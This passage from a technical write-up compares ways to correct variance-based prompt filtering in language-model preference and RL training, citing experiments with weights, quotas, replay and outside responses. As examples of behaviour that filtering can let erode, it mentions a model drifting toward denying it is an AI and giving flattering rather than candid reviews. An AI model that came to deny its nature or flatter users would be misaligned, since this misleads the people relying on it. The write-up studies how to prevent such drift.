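| Weighted sampling, no floor | 74.0 | 69.8 |
| Floor of 1% | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Floor of 5% | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| Floor of 10% | 72.5 | 72.2 |

Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as using every response in all but one case, and adding a floor removed the exception. Accuracy showed no clear trend with the size of the floor, and the differences may be partly due to chance. For models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, average accuracy changed by at most half a point. The 8-billion-parameter model matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy on competition problems with 51% fewer tokens in the update step, though generating the responses took as much computation as before.

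These results show that importance weights can work in reinforcement learning for language models, at least on mathematics. They don't show that weights can correct the bias from filtering prompts, and Mohri and colleagues didn't measure learned values.

The theory also limits the harm from leaving examples out entirely. The gradient of the remaining loss differs from the true gradient by at most $\frac{1}{n}\sum G_i$, where $n$ is the number of examples and the sum covers those left out. This is a sounder version of the argument that settled prompts don't matter because their gradients are small, since $G_i$ limits the gradient throughout training, not only at the start. For example, the question "Are you an AI assistant?" may have almost no gradient while the model answers truthfully and a large one after it drifts towards denial.

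### Corrections that change the data

Other corrections put prompts or responses back into the training set. The table compares them by the kinds of behaviour that a filter tends to underrepresent.

| Correction | Almost always right | Always wrong | Wrong very rarely | Varies in ways the judge ignores | Always on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with weights | Restores its influence | No help | Restores the few failures | Helps if a better judge labels the pairs | Keeps the few exceptions |
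| Uniform random share | Restores some influence | No help | Restores some failures | Helps if a better judge labels the pairs | Keeps a few exceptions |
| Quotas by topic | Protects listed topics | No help | More chances to find failures | Helps if a better judge labels the pairs | Little help |
| Retesting dropped prompts | Detects erosion | Detects new variation | Needs thousands of responses | No help | No help |
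| Replay of settled prompts | Limits drift | May entrench it | Little help | No help | May entrench it |
| Outside candidates | Rarely needed | Supplies the missing contrast | Supplies failures to reject | Needs a better judge | Supplies the other side |

**A uniform random share** is the simplest correction. The developer chooses some of the training prompts at random, regardless of variance, and doesn't apply importance weights to them. The training set still over-represents contested prompts, but every prompt has some chance of selection. When a reward model does the filtering and people do the labelling, a random share also lets people see pairs whose differences the reward model missed.

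Selecting preference data at random instead of actively probably does little harm. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, random selection matched or beat active selection more often than not. On harmlessness data with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection won more comparisons, but active selection better preserved accuracy on standard tests.

**Quotas by topic** are necessary for rare subjects. If one prompt in a thousand asks about the model's identity, a random sample of 600 prompts has a 55% chance of containing none. A quota guarantees a minimum number, but only for topics on the developer's list, and few developers would have listed the capitals of former states. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a similar but automatic correction, a term that favours prompts and responses unlike those already selected. This encourages variety but doesn't guarantee that any particular topic is included.

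**Retesting** means sampling new responses to dropped prompts during training. It can detect when the model has started to answer a question less truthfully, or when the essay reviews have become candid often enough to learn from. To detect rare failures, the developer has to pool responses across prompts. If a failure occurs once in a thousand responses, the developer needs about 3,000 responses, or eight for each of 375 malware prompts, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer can sample more heavily where failures seem likely and use LURE to estimate the overall rate. Farquhar and colleagues have few reservations about recommending weights for evaluation, because the model is no longer being fitted to the examples.

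Retesting takes generation time and often finds nothing. *LEEPS* (2026), a method for choosing prompts in reinforcement learning, likewise spends some of its fixed budget for exploring uncertain prompts on ones that produce groups with identical rewards. It directs exploration towards prompts whose rewards are likely to vary, but a developer checking for erosion would also have to revisit prompts that seem safe.

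**Replay** mixes settled prompts back into training to preserve good behaviour. It needs a loss that still acts when all responses score the same, such as the penalty for straying from the reference model or a DPO pair labelled each way half the time. Replay would apply the reference penalty directly to the old prompts, where it protects behaviour most. But replaying the essay prompt would preserve the flattery too, so the developer has to replay only prompts on which the model behaves well. The method in *Prompt replay* (2026) does nearly the reverse, storing prompts with a strong learning signal and mixing them with new ones. Models trained this way improved faster at first, then levelled off at the same accuracy as with ordinary training. Applied to values, the method would give contested prompts even more influence.

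**Outside candidates**, which are responses written by people or other models, are the main remedy when the model's own responses all show the same wrong behaviour. Adding one candid review to four flattering ones would raise the estimated preference variance enough for the filter to keep the prompt. Asking the same model for deliberately different responses can have a similar effect if it is able to write the missing kind.

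Evidence on how well outside candidates work is mixed. In DPO, opposing responses from another model moved stances on abortion by as much as 90 percentage points, but better responses from a larger model did not help on the hardest UltraFeedback prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and that on-policy data helped less than researchers had commonly assumed. A well-written candid review may therefore be useful even though the model would never have produced it.

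Developers shouldn't apply importance weights to these responses to make them look on-policy. The weight would be the model's own probability of writing the response, divided by the probability that the response's actual source would write it. For a candid review that the model almost never writes, the weight would be close to zero, which would remove the correction.

Comparing the policy's responses with one from another source can also show which low-variance prompts still need training. A reward model trained on comparisons within each prompt has no fixed zero, so a low average score doesn't prove that the responses are bad. If a competent judge prefers the outside response to all five of the policy's own, the policy is probably making the same mistake every time. If the judge prefers the policy's responses or sees no difference, the developer has some reason to leave the prompt out.
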